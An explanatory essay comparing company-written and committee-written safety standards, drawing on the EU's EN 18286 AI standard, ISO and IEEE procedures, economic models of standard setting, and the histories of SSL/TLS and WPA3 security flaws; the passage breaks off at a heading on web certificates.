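# Company safety standards and multi-stakeholder safety standards: what each catches, and when they converge in AI and other technologies

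## What a safety standard is, and who can write one

A safety standard is a written rule or method, meant for repeated use, that sets out what someone must do or show before a system counts as safe enough. A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model can write its own standard. It can decide alone which tests the model must pass before release, run the tests itself, and change the list a month later. A committee can also write one standard for many organisations. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC, two of the European Union's recognised standards organisations, published EN 18286, which sets requirements for any organisation that provides high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement.

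EN 18286 is the first European standard in support of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). That makes it a management standard, which sets out how an organisation should run itself. A technical standard concerns the product, such as the shape of a connector or the procedure for a reliability test. Mueller and Yoo draw this distinction in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) and warn that lawyers use "standard" in nearly the opposite sense. Lawyers call "do not drive unreasonably fast" a standard and a speed limit a rule, and the safety standards discussed here are closer to the speed limit.

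### Following, testing and enforcing

A company's design becomes a de facto standard when enough firms and customers adopt it, without any law or committee requiring them to. Mueller and Yoo's example is CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's software platform for running computations on its graphics processors, which was for a time almost indispensable for training advanced AI models. Firms can also choose to rely on such a standard less, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it bypassed CUDA for some functions.

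A de jure standard has the formal approval of a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Despite the Latin name, these standards are voluntary and gain legal force only if a law refers to them. The European Commission described how this happens in the EU in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, a recognised organisation writes it, and the Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume they comply with the matching part of the law. EN 18286 has completed this process. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the reference ties the standard to Article 17 of the AI Act,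 on quality management, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date the reference takes effect.

Writing a standard, testing a system against it and enforcing it are separate jobs. A strict standard achieves little if nobody tests systems against it or if failing has no consequences. A company with its own release policy can do all three jobs. Its staff write the policy and run the tests, and its executives decide what happens after a failure. JTC 21, a joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, had the job of writing EN 18286. Commission officials attend its meetings as non-voting observers, and the Commission says they have no power over the technical content and can only decide whether to endorse the finished text. Either the developer's employees or an outside evaluator (a person or body that does not work for the developer) may test a system.

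### Four kinds of author

A company standard is a safety standard that one company writes and changes alone. AI developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of model capability to tests and safeguards, are company standards. A leading company is one whose standard other firms follow because of the company's market share, because it controls access to something they need, or because it was first.

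An industry association can write the rule instead. Mueller and Yoo note that some standards bodies are consortia with mostly corporate members. When every member belongs to the regulated industry, the result is an association standard. The closest body to this in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a small alliance of leading developers that tries to identify best practices for frontier models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability for their time.

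A multi-stakeholder standard is one that people outside the regulated industry, such as researchers, consumer groups, trade unions or officials, help write, with some real say in the result. Mueller and Yoo concede that "multistakeholder" has no universally accepted definition, but their working definition also requires two or more classes of actors to share authority over a matter of public concern. Calling a standard multi-stakeholder, or letting outsiders attend meetings, is therefore not enough. JTC 21 is hard to classify. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status there, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC. They may comment on a draft, while the participating countries vote on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies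 dominate the work. JTC 21 is therefore formally multi-stakeholder, but its critics dispute how much say outsiders really have.

Finally, governments can write standards and make them binding. Mueller and Yoo think governments have done this badly. Their most notorious example is the Clipper Chip, a hardware system that the US government hoped would give law enforcement access to encrypted communications. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze published serious security flaws in it. Few adopted the chip, and the government dropped it within a few years. But Mueller and Yoo are arguing for private standards, and a failure chosen to support that argument can't show that governments write worse rules than companies do. They argue more convincingly that when a binding specification contains a mistake, everyone has to adopt the mistake.

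### How a consensus body makes a standard

The members of ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies. A committee's "participating members" are the national bodies that take an active part in its work. The current edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) prescribes the following route.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What it takes to pass |
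|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of participating members voting; at least four or five of them must also nominate experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | No fixed length | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
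| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final draft, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks | Same as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | No vote |

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, assuming one committee draft and no repeat ballots. Most of the remaining time goes on drafting and answering comments, since the committee has to respond to all of them. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee gets a one-time extension of up to a year. The chair may shorten the process by omitting the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight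 to publication. For an urgent need, a committee can also issue a Publicly Available Specification, a lesser kind of document, and may adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. A rule from a company or an association could enter the ISO system largely unchanged this way.

In these procedures, "consensus" means general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which interests are important and whether their opposition is sustained. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. Once a draft reaches the formal ballots, the outcome depends on the vote count, and a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. An objector who thinks that a standard pursues the wrong goal therefore has to turn the complaint into a technical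 one, which presumably suits engineers better than it suits consumer groups.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) puts each standard to a vote of either individuals or organisations. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a project begins with an authorisation request and then has four years, with extensions possible. A working group drafts the text in meetings open to all interested parties. A separate balloting group then votes on it, and no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than one-third of that group. This limit guards against capture by the industry, but it depends on individual voters classifying themselves accurately. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days, and at least 75% of ballots must be returned. The working group or a part of it must then consider every comment and explain each rejection. Once approval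 reaches 75%, later rounds cover only changed passages, anything those changes affect, and unresolved objections.

European standards take longer than the ISO limits suggest. They average about six years, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report. EN 18286 took a little over three years. The Commission requested it in May 2023, the public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and it was adopted in July 2026. To speed up work, CEN and CENELEC also allowed AI standards to skip the last formal vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents this as exceptional and temporary. When a standard skips the vote, the committee doesn't address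 the enquiry comments until the next version. EN 18286 seems not to have used the option, since its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), though they may begin earlier.

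### Membership and openness

Standards differ in membership and openness. Membership is how many parties write the rule and which interests they represent. Openness is whether someone who had no part in writing the rule can read it, see the evidence behind it, and inspect and attack the system it covers. A standard with broad membership isn't necessarily open, though people often assume it is.

Outsiders have had trouble learning who JTC 21's many members are. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission, which had requested the standards and would later decide whether to give them legal effect, answered in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The process was still fairly open,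 since seven Commission officials had registered as observers and the drafts go out for public enquiry. But a reader of a draft cannot easily tell whose employees wrote a given clause. The IEEE has stricter rules, which require participants to disclose their employers and other affiliations and require the minutes to list them.

Most finished ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall, because both organizations earn income from selling them. Following judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission has proposed codifying public access to standards that support EU law.

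A standard can also have a single author and still be very open. A company could publish its rule, test results and code, and invite outsiders to try to break the system. Something similar happened with the Clipper Chip, where the government was the only author and Blaze, then at AT&T, found the flaws from outside.

Openness to attack matters for safety because it helps surface failure modes, the specific ways in which a system, or the procedure meant to keep it safe, can go wrong. Surfacing a failure mode means making it known to people outside the team responsible for the system who can act on it. An outsider with access to the system can do this without a vote on the standard, while a committee member who sees only the draft text may never come across the problem.

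### Four questions for each case

Four questions bring these differences out in any particular case.

1. Who wrote the rule, and did people outside the industry have a vote or only a chance to comment?
2. Who could check it, with what access to the system?
3. Who found the deciding failure, the one that did most to show whether the rule worked, and how long did others take to learn of it?
4. Did the rule then change?

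The answer to the last question also shows whether a company's rule and a wider group's rule are converging, meaning that they come to require the same things of the same parties, or diverging.

The total numbers of failures that surfaced under each kind of standard are hard to compare, because people find more flaws when they look harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system has 40 flaws, and its few testers find four and publish two. Another system has only 10 flaws, but many outsiders examine it, find eight, and publish them all. The second system has a quarter of the flaws but four times the public count. Differences in reporting distort the totals further, and Mueller and Yoo list a common protocol for reporting flaws in AI models among the standards that would be worth writing. Tracing a single failure from its discovery to the change in the rule is less simple than counting,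 but it avoids some of these problems. It does require a judgement about which failure to trace.

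## What economic theory predicts about companies and committees

Economists who study standards have mostly studied compatibility, meaning which plug, file format or network protocol an industry will share. Two firms choosing a standard both gain from a common design, but each prefers its own, because the loser may have to redesign its products or pay royalties. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways for the firms to choose. In the market, they make irrevocable choices without talking, and get a common standard if one chooses first and the other follows. In a committee, they negotiate before either commits. In a hybrid, they negotiate, but either can also commit on its own.

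The committee is slower than the market but more likely to reach agreement. Farrell and Saloner found that it does better overall, even after allowing for the value of speed, and that a mixture of the two does better still.

### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows why firms can struggle to agree on a standard. Firms A and B each decide whether to insist on their own design or adopt the other's. If they settle on one design, the firm that created it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they stay incompatible and get 1 each. If each adopts the other's design, they are still incompatible and get 0 each. The table gives A's payoff first.

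| | B insists | B adopts A's design |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A adopts B's design | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If A commits first and B can see it, B does best to follow, since 2 is better than 1. This is how a leading company sets a standard. But suppose they choose at the same moment, and neither has any reason to expect the other to give way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm insists with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between its two options:

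- Insisting pays 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p.
- Adopting pays 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.

These are equal when p = 3/4. The firms match only if exactly one of them insists, which happens with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. So two firms that both want a common standard fail to get one five times out of eight, and each has an expected payoff of only 1.5.

If the firms meet first, they reach a deal when exactly one offers to give way. Otherwise they play the game above, which is worth 1.5 to each. If a failed meeting leaves each firm with an expected payoff of w, the same algebra gives p = (3 − w)/(5 − 2w), so with w = 1.5, p is again 3/4. The meeting therefore succeeds 3/8 of the time, and the firms still coordinate in the later game after 3/8 of failed meetings. Their overall chance of coordinating is 39/64, or about 61%. Adding the meeting raises each firm's expected payoff from 1.5 to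 1.875.

A second meeting helps much less. Failure at the first now leaves each firm with 1.875, so neither has much reason to give way, and each insists with probability 0.9. The overall chance of agreement rises only to 68%, and it never reaches 69% however many free meetings the firms add.

This changes when each failed meeting reduces the value of any later deal by a tenth. If the firms keep meeting until they agree, each insists with probability 0.84, and a meeting succeeds about 27% of the time. They always agree eventually, after 3.7 meetings on average, and each firm's expected payoff is 1.96. That is more than the 1.5 from choosing without talking, but delay makes it about a fifth less than the 2.5 each would have expected from tossing a coin at the start.

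A coin toss avoids delay but ignores quality. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) studied a contest in which each side privately knows how good its own proposal is, and delay helps select the better one. They found that choosing at random immediately can be better or worse than waiting, depending on how much quality matters. They also found that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even if it knows nothing about the proposals.

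In the mixed system, a firm can break the deadlock by shipping its product. Once A has shipped, B gets 2 by following and 1 by holding out. But if both ship at once, they get only 1 each. Farrell and Saloner found that the option to act alone still improves the committee, and that the mixed system behaves more like a plain committee as agreement matters more relative to the conflict. A company standard published during a committee's work could therefore help the committee finish.

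### Delay in a real committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes the protocols the internet runs on, keeps public archives of its drafts and mailing lists. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used these archives to follow 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from an academic network into a commercial one. He measured commercial interest by the share of a working group's mailing list that came from company-type addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

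Commercial groups might be slow because they work on harder technology. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe estimated how much longer each type took as commercial participation rose, then subtracted the increase for the unendorsed documents from the increase for the standards.

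Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. After the subtraction, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation added roughly eight months. The estimate assumes that nobody fights over the unendorsed documents, but authors could have moved contested proposals onto that track. Simcoe tried several corrections for this, including one based on the wording of first drafts, but firms weren't randomly assigned to committees.

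Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests this is because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. Outsiders, like companies, may therefore slow a committee down.

Some of the delay is also useful, because designs improve in the meantime. Mueller and Yoo recall that ISO planned a network architecture, Open Systems Interconnection, before anyone had much experience of what worked. It was far too complicated and lost to IETF protocols that engineers had already tried in running code.

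### Choosing a friendly committee

In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), a sponsor, such as a company promoting a technology, chooses among standards bodies that differ in how much they favour sponsors over users. The chosen body examines the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A body that favours sponsors is more likely to endorse the proposal, but users know this and give its endorsement less weight. The sponsor therefore picks the most sponsor-friendly body whose endorsement will still persuade users to adopt the proposal.

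Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users rate a strong proposal 1 point below what they already have and a weak one 3 points below. Hidden quality, which only the body can see, adds anything from −4 to +4, with all values equally likely. If a body endorses everything above −2, the average hidden quality of what it endorses is +1, which is just enough for users to accept the strong proposal. The strong sponsor can therefore use this lenient body and wins endorsement 75% of the time. The weak sponsor needs an average of +3, so it must use a body that endorses only above +2, and it wins endorsement 25% of the time. If it makes a concession worth 1 point to users, such as cheaper licences, it can use a body with a cut-off of 0 and win endorsement half the time.

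Sponsors of weaker proposals therefore go to tougher bodies and make larger concessions. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, looked for this pattern in nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. They then compared the scores with the concessions the bodies required of sponsors.

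Bodies that required royalty-free patent licences scored an average of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Across the sample, friendliness and concessions had a correlation of −0.53. All-corporate membership was one of the two features most consistently linked with weaker demands, which is a reason to watch association standards closely. But only 9% of the bodies required royalty-free licences and 9% had a procedure for resolving disputes, so these comparisons rest on few organisations. The sample also left out bodies that had already failed, and Chiao and colleagues observed the rules of each body, not how sponsors chose between bodies.

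### Where the models fail for safety

A firm benefits from matching its rival's connector, so in the worked example, once the firms have agreed on a design, either one would lose by abandoning it. Firms often lack this incentive to follow safety rules. Suppose extra testing costs a firm 2, saves it 1 in complaints from its own customers, and saves people outside the firm 5. The testing is worth 6 in total, but the firm loses 1 by doing it, whatever its rivals do, so the members of a committee could unanimously agree to require the testing and then all ignore the rule.

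Simcoe acknowledges this limit, noting that compatibility standards are useful to study precisely because they enforce themselves, which removes the problem of monitoring people afterwards. Safety rules do need monitoring, because a skipped test, unlike a plug that doesn't fit, may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

The predictions about delay and forum shopping change too. Firms in the worked example eventually give way because they lose money without a standard, but a firm that is comfortable without a safety rule can let the committee talk for years. In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor avoids very lenient bodies because sceptical users would refuse to buy. If the people at risk are bystanders rather than customers, their scepticism doesn't reduce the sponsor's sales.

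There are exceptions. A security protocol can be both a safety rule and a compatibility standard if a product without it can't connect. Firms may also share a reputation, so one company's accident hurts them all and gives them a reason to police one another.

### Mueller and Yoo's case for voluntary AI standards

Mueller and Yoo argue for governing AI mainly through private, voluntary standards written in open bodies. They say that developers know their systems better than regulators do, and that rival standards can compete until the better one wins, as Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. Standards bodies also compete. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, grew tired of the IETF's slow debates and helped found the World Wide Web Consortium, which successfully standardised the web.

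Both examples are about compatibility. Safety rules are different, which is the strongest objection to their proposal and one they raise themselves. Some AI standards will cost a company money and bring it no immediate benefit. Their example is a standard for reducing algorithmic bias. Companies might not adopt such a standard, or might move to a body that will write a weaker one.

They have three main replies. Companies may adopt strict standards to head off stricter laws. Courts may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, which gives firms that could be sued a reason to comply. And companies that left for a lenient body would face a public backlash if the researchers and civil society groups who stayed behind wrote a stricter standard.

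Any of these would be enough in the testing example if it were worth more than 1 to the firm. The backlash reply is the least convincing because it assumes that outsiders could write a credible technical standard alone, yet Mueller and Yoo also describe how lack of money and expertise keeps these groups out of standards work. The threat of legislation is more plausible, but it only works while companies believe it, and much of the argument for private standards is that governments are slow and short of expertise. Liability seems the strongest of the three, since courts can impose it without a new law, but it comes after the harm, and the victim has to trace the harm to the company.

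Objectors on a consensus committee usually have no veto, so Mueller and Yoo also suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, such as civil society. Each group could then block agreement, and Simcoe's results suggest that this could slow the committee down.

### When the two kinds of standard should converge

These models suggest five conditions under which a company's safety standard and a wider group's are more likely to converge. The conditions are inferences, since the economists built their models to study compatibility and certification, and none of them states or tests this list for safety rules.

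1. Breaking the rule costs the firm that breaks it. The product might not connect, or a gatekeeper, customer, insurer or court might penalise the firm. If companies converge on an expensive rule and keep to it without any such pressure, this condition is wrong.
2. People outside the company can check compliance. Where they can't, the written rules may converge while practice does not.
3. Firms have little invested in their own versions. Convergence should be quicker before they have built products around a rule, and slower when the choice of rule decides who has to redesign.
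4. Someone can end a deadlock. This could be a leading company whose choice the others have to follow, or a neutral party with the power to decide. Without either, rival rules should persist for longer.
5. The people at risk can reject a weak endorsement, and their rejection costs the company something. Otherwise it can take its rule to a friendlier body, and the standards should diverge.

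## Web encryption: Netscape's SSL and the internet engineers' TLS

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) is a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, that encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website. Netscape Communications, then the leading browser maker, wrote it alone in the mid-1990s, as companies began taking orders and card numbers online. The IETF, an open committee, wrote the later versions, called Transport Layer Security (TLS), which now protect most web traffic. SSL and TLS are compatibility standards as well as safety standards, because a browser and a website can't connect securely unless they share a version.

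An SSL connection begins with a handshake. The browser and the website agree on an encryption method, and the website presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker has approved the issuer. The two sides then set up a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that follows. Anyone who works out the key can read the traffic they intercept.

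Someone broke SSL version 1 within ten minutes of its unveiling, according to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications* (1996). Netscape shipped SSL 2.0 with its Navigator browser in 1995, and because Navigator was popular and free, the protocol spread quickly. It had several weaknesses, including no defence against downgrade attacks, in which someone between the browser and the website alters the opening messages so that both sides use weaker encryption than they could have. The IETF didn't formally tell developers to stop using SSL 2.0 until 2011. In February 2018, about 3.5% of the roughly 150,000 popular websites in the SSL Pulse survey still accepted it.

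### Guessable keys in Netscape's browser

The best-known failure of 1995 was in Netscape's browser rather than in the SSL protocol. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* describes how Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two PhD students at Berkeley, reverse-engineered the way the browser chose its secret keys after Netscape would not release the details. In *Netscape's RNG*, a post to a cryptography mailing list on 29 August 1995, Goldberg credits another member, whose name he had forgotten, with suggesting that somebody look.

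A computer can't produce truly random numbers by calculation alone, so a program starts from a number called a seed and scrambles it into a longer, random-looking sequence. Anyone who knows the seed and the scrambling method can produce the same sequence, so an encryption key made from it is no harder to guess than the seed. On Unix computers, Netscape's seed came from the time of day and two process numbers, which the operating system assigns to running programs.

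Cryptographers measure the difficulty of guessing in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Goldberg and Wagner's count for an eavesdropper without an account on the computer goes as follows:

- The eavesdropper can work out the time to the second from the intercepted traffic, so the seconds add nothing.
- The microseconds have a million possible values, or about 20 bits.
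- The process numbers have 15 bits each, but Netscape added them together so that they partly overlapped, which left about 27 bits instead of 30.

That makes at most 47 bits, or about 140 trillion possible keys. The version sold in the United States was supposed to have 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, more than a trillion trillion times as many.

In 1995, Goldberg and Wagner tested a million keys in about 25 seconds on one workstation. At that speed, searching all 140 trillion keys would take about 110 years. But the process numbers weren't secret. Someone with an account on the same computer could look them up and then try the million possible values for the microseconds, which would take about 25 seconds. Goldberg and Wagner thought that a remote attacker could estimate the process numbers well enough to succeed within minutes. They hadn't measured this, as they had the 25 seconds,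 but it is plausible, since ten remaining combinations would mean ten million guesses, which would take a little over four minutes.

Most users had weaker protection anyway, because US export rules limited the international version, which nearly everyone used, to 40-bit keys. Volunteers pooling spare computer time had already searched every possible 40-bit key in as little as 30 hours. Netscape's mistake weakened these users' protection further.

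Netscape reacted quickly. By 20 September, Netscape engineer Jeff Weinstein had admitted on the mailing list that he had not thought to examine the seed code when he took over the company's security library. May (1995) quotes his message in *Re: netscape's response*. On 25 September, less than four weeks after Goldberg's first post, Netscape's Taher ElGamal (1995), in *Random seed*, asked outside experts to help make sure the fix was right. Netscape also published the code of the fix, though not of its other security modules. The head of RSA Data Security, a cryptography company, said Netscape had declined his offer to review the browser's security before its release.

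Goldberg and Wagner caught this mistake without seeing the source code, so they went too far in concluding that the only way to catch such mistakes is to show the code to security experts. It is fairer to conclude that secrecy makes outside checking slow and tedious, so fewer people do it. The episode is good evidence for outside checking but only weak evidence about who should write a standard, because Netscape could have generated bad keys even for a perfect protocol written by a committee.

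### How the IETF took over

After Netscape published SSL 2.0, Microsoft created a similar protocol called PCT, which it claimed fixed some of SSL 2.0's shortcomings, according to O'Reilly's *The SSL/TLS Protocol*. Only Microsoft's own browser and server software supported it. Netscape did not want Microsoft to take over the standard, so it released SSL 3.0, a more thorough redesign, in 1996. If each company had kept its own protocol, websites might have had to support two incompatible kinds of encryption.

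They negotiated instead and agreed that the IETF should take over the protocol. In March 1997 Tim Dierks and Christopher Allen of Consensus Development, a small company, published a draft that was very similar to SSL 3.0, as O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* recounts. The main differences were a stronger method for detecting altered messages and a slightly different list of encryption methods. Some changes, and the new name, reportedly served to keep the IETF from appearing to rubber-stamp Netscape's work. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in January 1999.

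This resembles the worked example in which two firms each insist on their own design. The IETF gave Netscape and Microsoft an option that neither owned, so neither had to adopt its rival's protocol under its rival's name. SSL and TLS converged almost completely because the IETF adopted Netscape's text, along with some of its weaknesses.

### Serious flaws under an open committee

Anyone can join an IETF working group and read its drafts, yet the IETF's versions of TLS had serious flaws for years. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) calls the process behind TLS 1.2 and earlier versions reactive, because the working group designed and released a version, researchers broke it, and the group then patched it.

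| Attack | Year | What it affected | Weakness | Consequence | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 2011 | TLS 1.0, from the IETF | Predictable starting values for encryption | Theft of the cookies that keep users logged in | 1995 |
| POODLE | 2014 | SSL 3.0, from Netscape | Filler data that the receiver could not fully check | Theft of cookies after a forced return to the old version | 2002, for a related flaw |
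| Logjam | 2015 | TLS connections to servers that still allowed export-grade keys | No protection against a switch to 512-bit keys | Interception of supposedly secure traffic | 1996, for a related flaw |

The BEAST attack exploited the committee's clearest failure. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had pointed out the underlying weakness in 1995, but the IETF included it in TLS 1.0 and removed it only in TLS 1.1, in 2006. BEAST still worked in 2011 because websites and browsers had been slow to upgrade, and because the attackers had found a way to exploit the weakness from inside the victim's browser.

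Netscape designed SSL 3.0, the protocol that POODLE broke. The IETF contributed to the failure by leaving SSL 3.0 available for so long. It approved the document withdrawing the protocol, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015), only in April 2015. Several parties share responsibility for Logjam. The weak keys existed because of US export rules, and the IETF dropped them from TLS 1.1 onwards. But almost all servers still supported TLS 1.0, and many left the weak option switched on.

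The committee sometimes accepted weaknesses it knew about. When it released TLS 1.1, it left in place a tiny difference in processing time that could reveal something about encrypted data, because it believed nobody could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson showed that an attacker could. The fix added about 500 lines of code to OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of the protocol.

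Compatibility explains part of this slowness, since a website that dropped an old version would lose visitors whose browsers needed it. The wider TLS community also tended to wait for a working attack before replacing a doubtful design. Anyone could join the working group, but this didn't help much in finding flaws because few academic cryptographers helped write the early versions. They had little reason to, since they gained the most recognition by breaking a protocol that millions of people already used.

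The number of attacks isn't evidence that the committee did worse than Netscape, since far more people examined TLS than SSL 2.0, and for longer. But the delays are hard to excuse. Sixteen years passed between Rogaway's warning and BEAST, and for most of that time anyone could read both the warning and the standard.

### Analysis before release

For TLS 1.3, the working group asked academics to analyse the drafts formally (Blanchet, 2017, *TLS 1.3 Verification*) and tried to fix the problems they found before releasing the standard rather than after. Researchers presented their results to the group at a workshop in February 2016, and some contributed parts of the design. Paterson and van der Merwe call this approach proactive.

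*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016), for example, describes a mathematical model of the tenth draft, written for Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has certain properties and can reveal an attack when it doesn't. The model let an attacker intercept and change messages across any number of simultaneous connections. Tamarin couldn't complete the proofs unaided, so the researchers broke them into smaller steps by hand. They showed that, within the model, the draft kept keys secret and let each side verify the other's identity.

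Cremers and colleagues then added to their analysis a feature that the working group was planning. Normally only the website proves its identity, but some services also require proof from the user, and the feature would let a server ask for this later in a session. They found that an attacker could use it to impersonate a user, because the user's digital signature did not cover enough of the session to tie it to that session alone. If a user connected to a malicious server, the attacker running it could pass the user's signature to a different server and be accepted there as the user.

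The working group fixed this flaw in draft 11 by making the signature cover more of the handshake. Someone had already proposed the same change, but the group had not realised that security depended on it. Without the analysis, the group might have made the change anyway or dropped it as unnecessary. A separate team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure. It did not report this problem, presumably because the new feature was not officially part of that draft and so was not in the team's model.

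The researchers were not complete outsiders either. Two of them did part of the work as interns at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One of the two, van der Merwe, was helping to assess a process she had taken part in. The new process also benefited from analysis tools that barely existed when the IETF wrote TLS 1.2. And the group removed many old and weak options from TLS 1.3, which would have made it safer under any process. The Cremers result is still strong evidence for analysis before release, because the researchers found a specific flaw and the group removed it before anyone relied on the feature.

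*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2014) was available as a draft by April 2014, and the finished standard appeared more than four years later, in 2018. That is about twice the average time Simcoe measured for IETF standards of the 1990s and early 2000s.

Google also influenced the new version. In 2013 its engineers had designed their own encryption for QUIC, a protocol that reduces the delay in opening a connection, and this put pressure on the working group to make TLS faster. The two efforts later converged. According to the IETF's *Using TLS in Applications*, QUIC now requires TLS 1.3 and ends a connection if the other side uses an older version.

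TLS 1.3 came from a working group with open membership, yet it suits the web much better than it suits factories. It dropped an older way of setting up keys that let anyone who later obtained a website's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic. Browser makers and cryptographers wanted the change, but large companies used the old method to monitor traffic on their own networks. An employee of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, objected in an exchange that TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces, and the working group dropped the method anyway. *TLS-LTS* (Gutmann, 2026) puts adoption of TLS 1.3 in industrial equipment and other embedded control systems at "still essentially zero", with some systems only now moving from TLS 1.0 to 1.2.

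Later changes to TLS are not automatically analyzed before release. *Proposal: a TLS formal analysis triage panel* set out a plan for volunteer researchers to advise on which changes need new proofs, with the working group still making the decision. The group's chairs adopted a version of it. A proposed method of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is now testing the plan. *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM* (2026) argues that the method undermines an assumption behind existing proofs of TLS, and its authors have formally asked the chairs to start a review.

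### WPA3, an association standard

In 2018, the year the IETF finished TLS 1.3, the Wi-Fi Alliance launched WPA3, a security certification for wireless networks. The Alliance is an association of companies, and its members developed WPA3 privately, so independent researchers could not examine the drafts as they had for TLS 1.3. Under WPA3's predecessor, WPA2, someone who recorded a device joining a network could test password guesses against the recording offline. One of WPA3's main improvements was supposed to be a new handshake, called Dragonfly, that prevented this.

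In April 2019 Vanhoef and Ronen (2019), in *Dragonblood*, showed that it often did not. They found three main types of flaw:

- Side channels, in which the time a device takes or the way it uses its memory leaks information about the password. An attacker could use the leak to test guesses offline, which WPA3 was meant to prevent.
- Downgrade attacks, which push devices back to weaker security.
- Denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a device so that it stops working properly.

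Vanhoef and Ronen also found severe vulnerabilities in every WPA3 or EAP-pwd implementation they examined. EAP-pwd is a login method for company networks that uses the same handshake. A Wi-Fi Alliance vice president urged people not to panic, according to Dark Reading's *'Dragonblood' Vulnerabilities Seep Into WPA3 Secure Wifi Handshake*. The researchers reported that the official standards were adopting their design fixes.

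Bit-tech (2019) reports that the researchers blamed the way the Alliance had developed WPA3. Their criticism is reasonable on timing. Manufacturers were already selling WPA3 devices when the researchers published, within about a year of the launch, whereas nobody had deployed the TLS feature that Cremers and colleagues broke. Secrecy explains the flaws themselves less well. The Alliance chose Dragonfly from existing standards, so outsiders could have examined the handshake earlier. Wi-Fi's first security scheme, WEP, came from an IEEE committee in the late 1990s, and researchers broke it in 2001.

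## Web certificates: Google's public logs and the CA/Browser Forum

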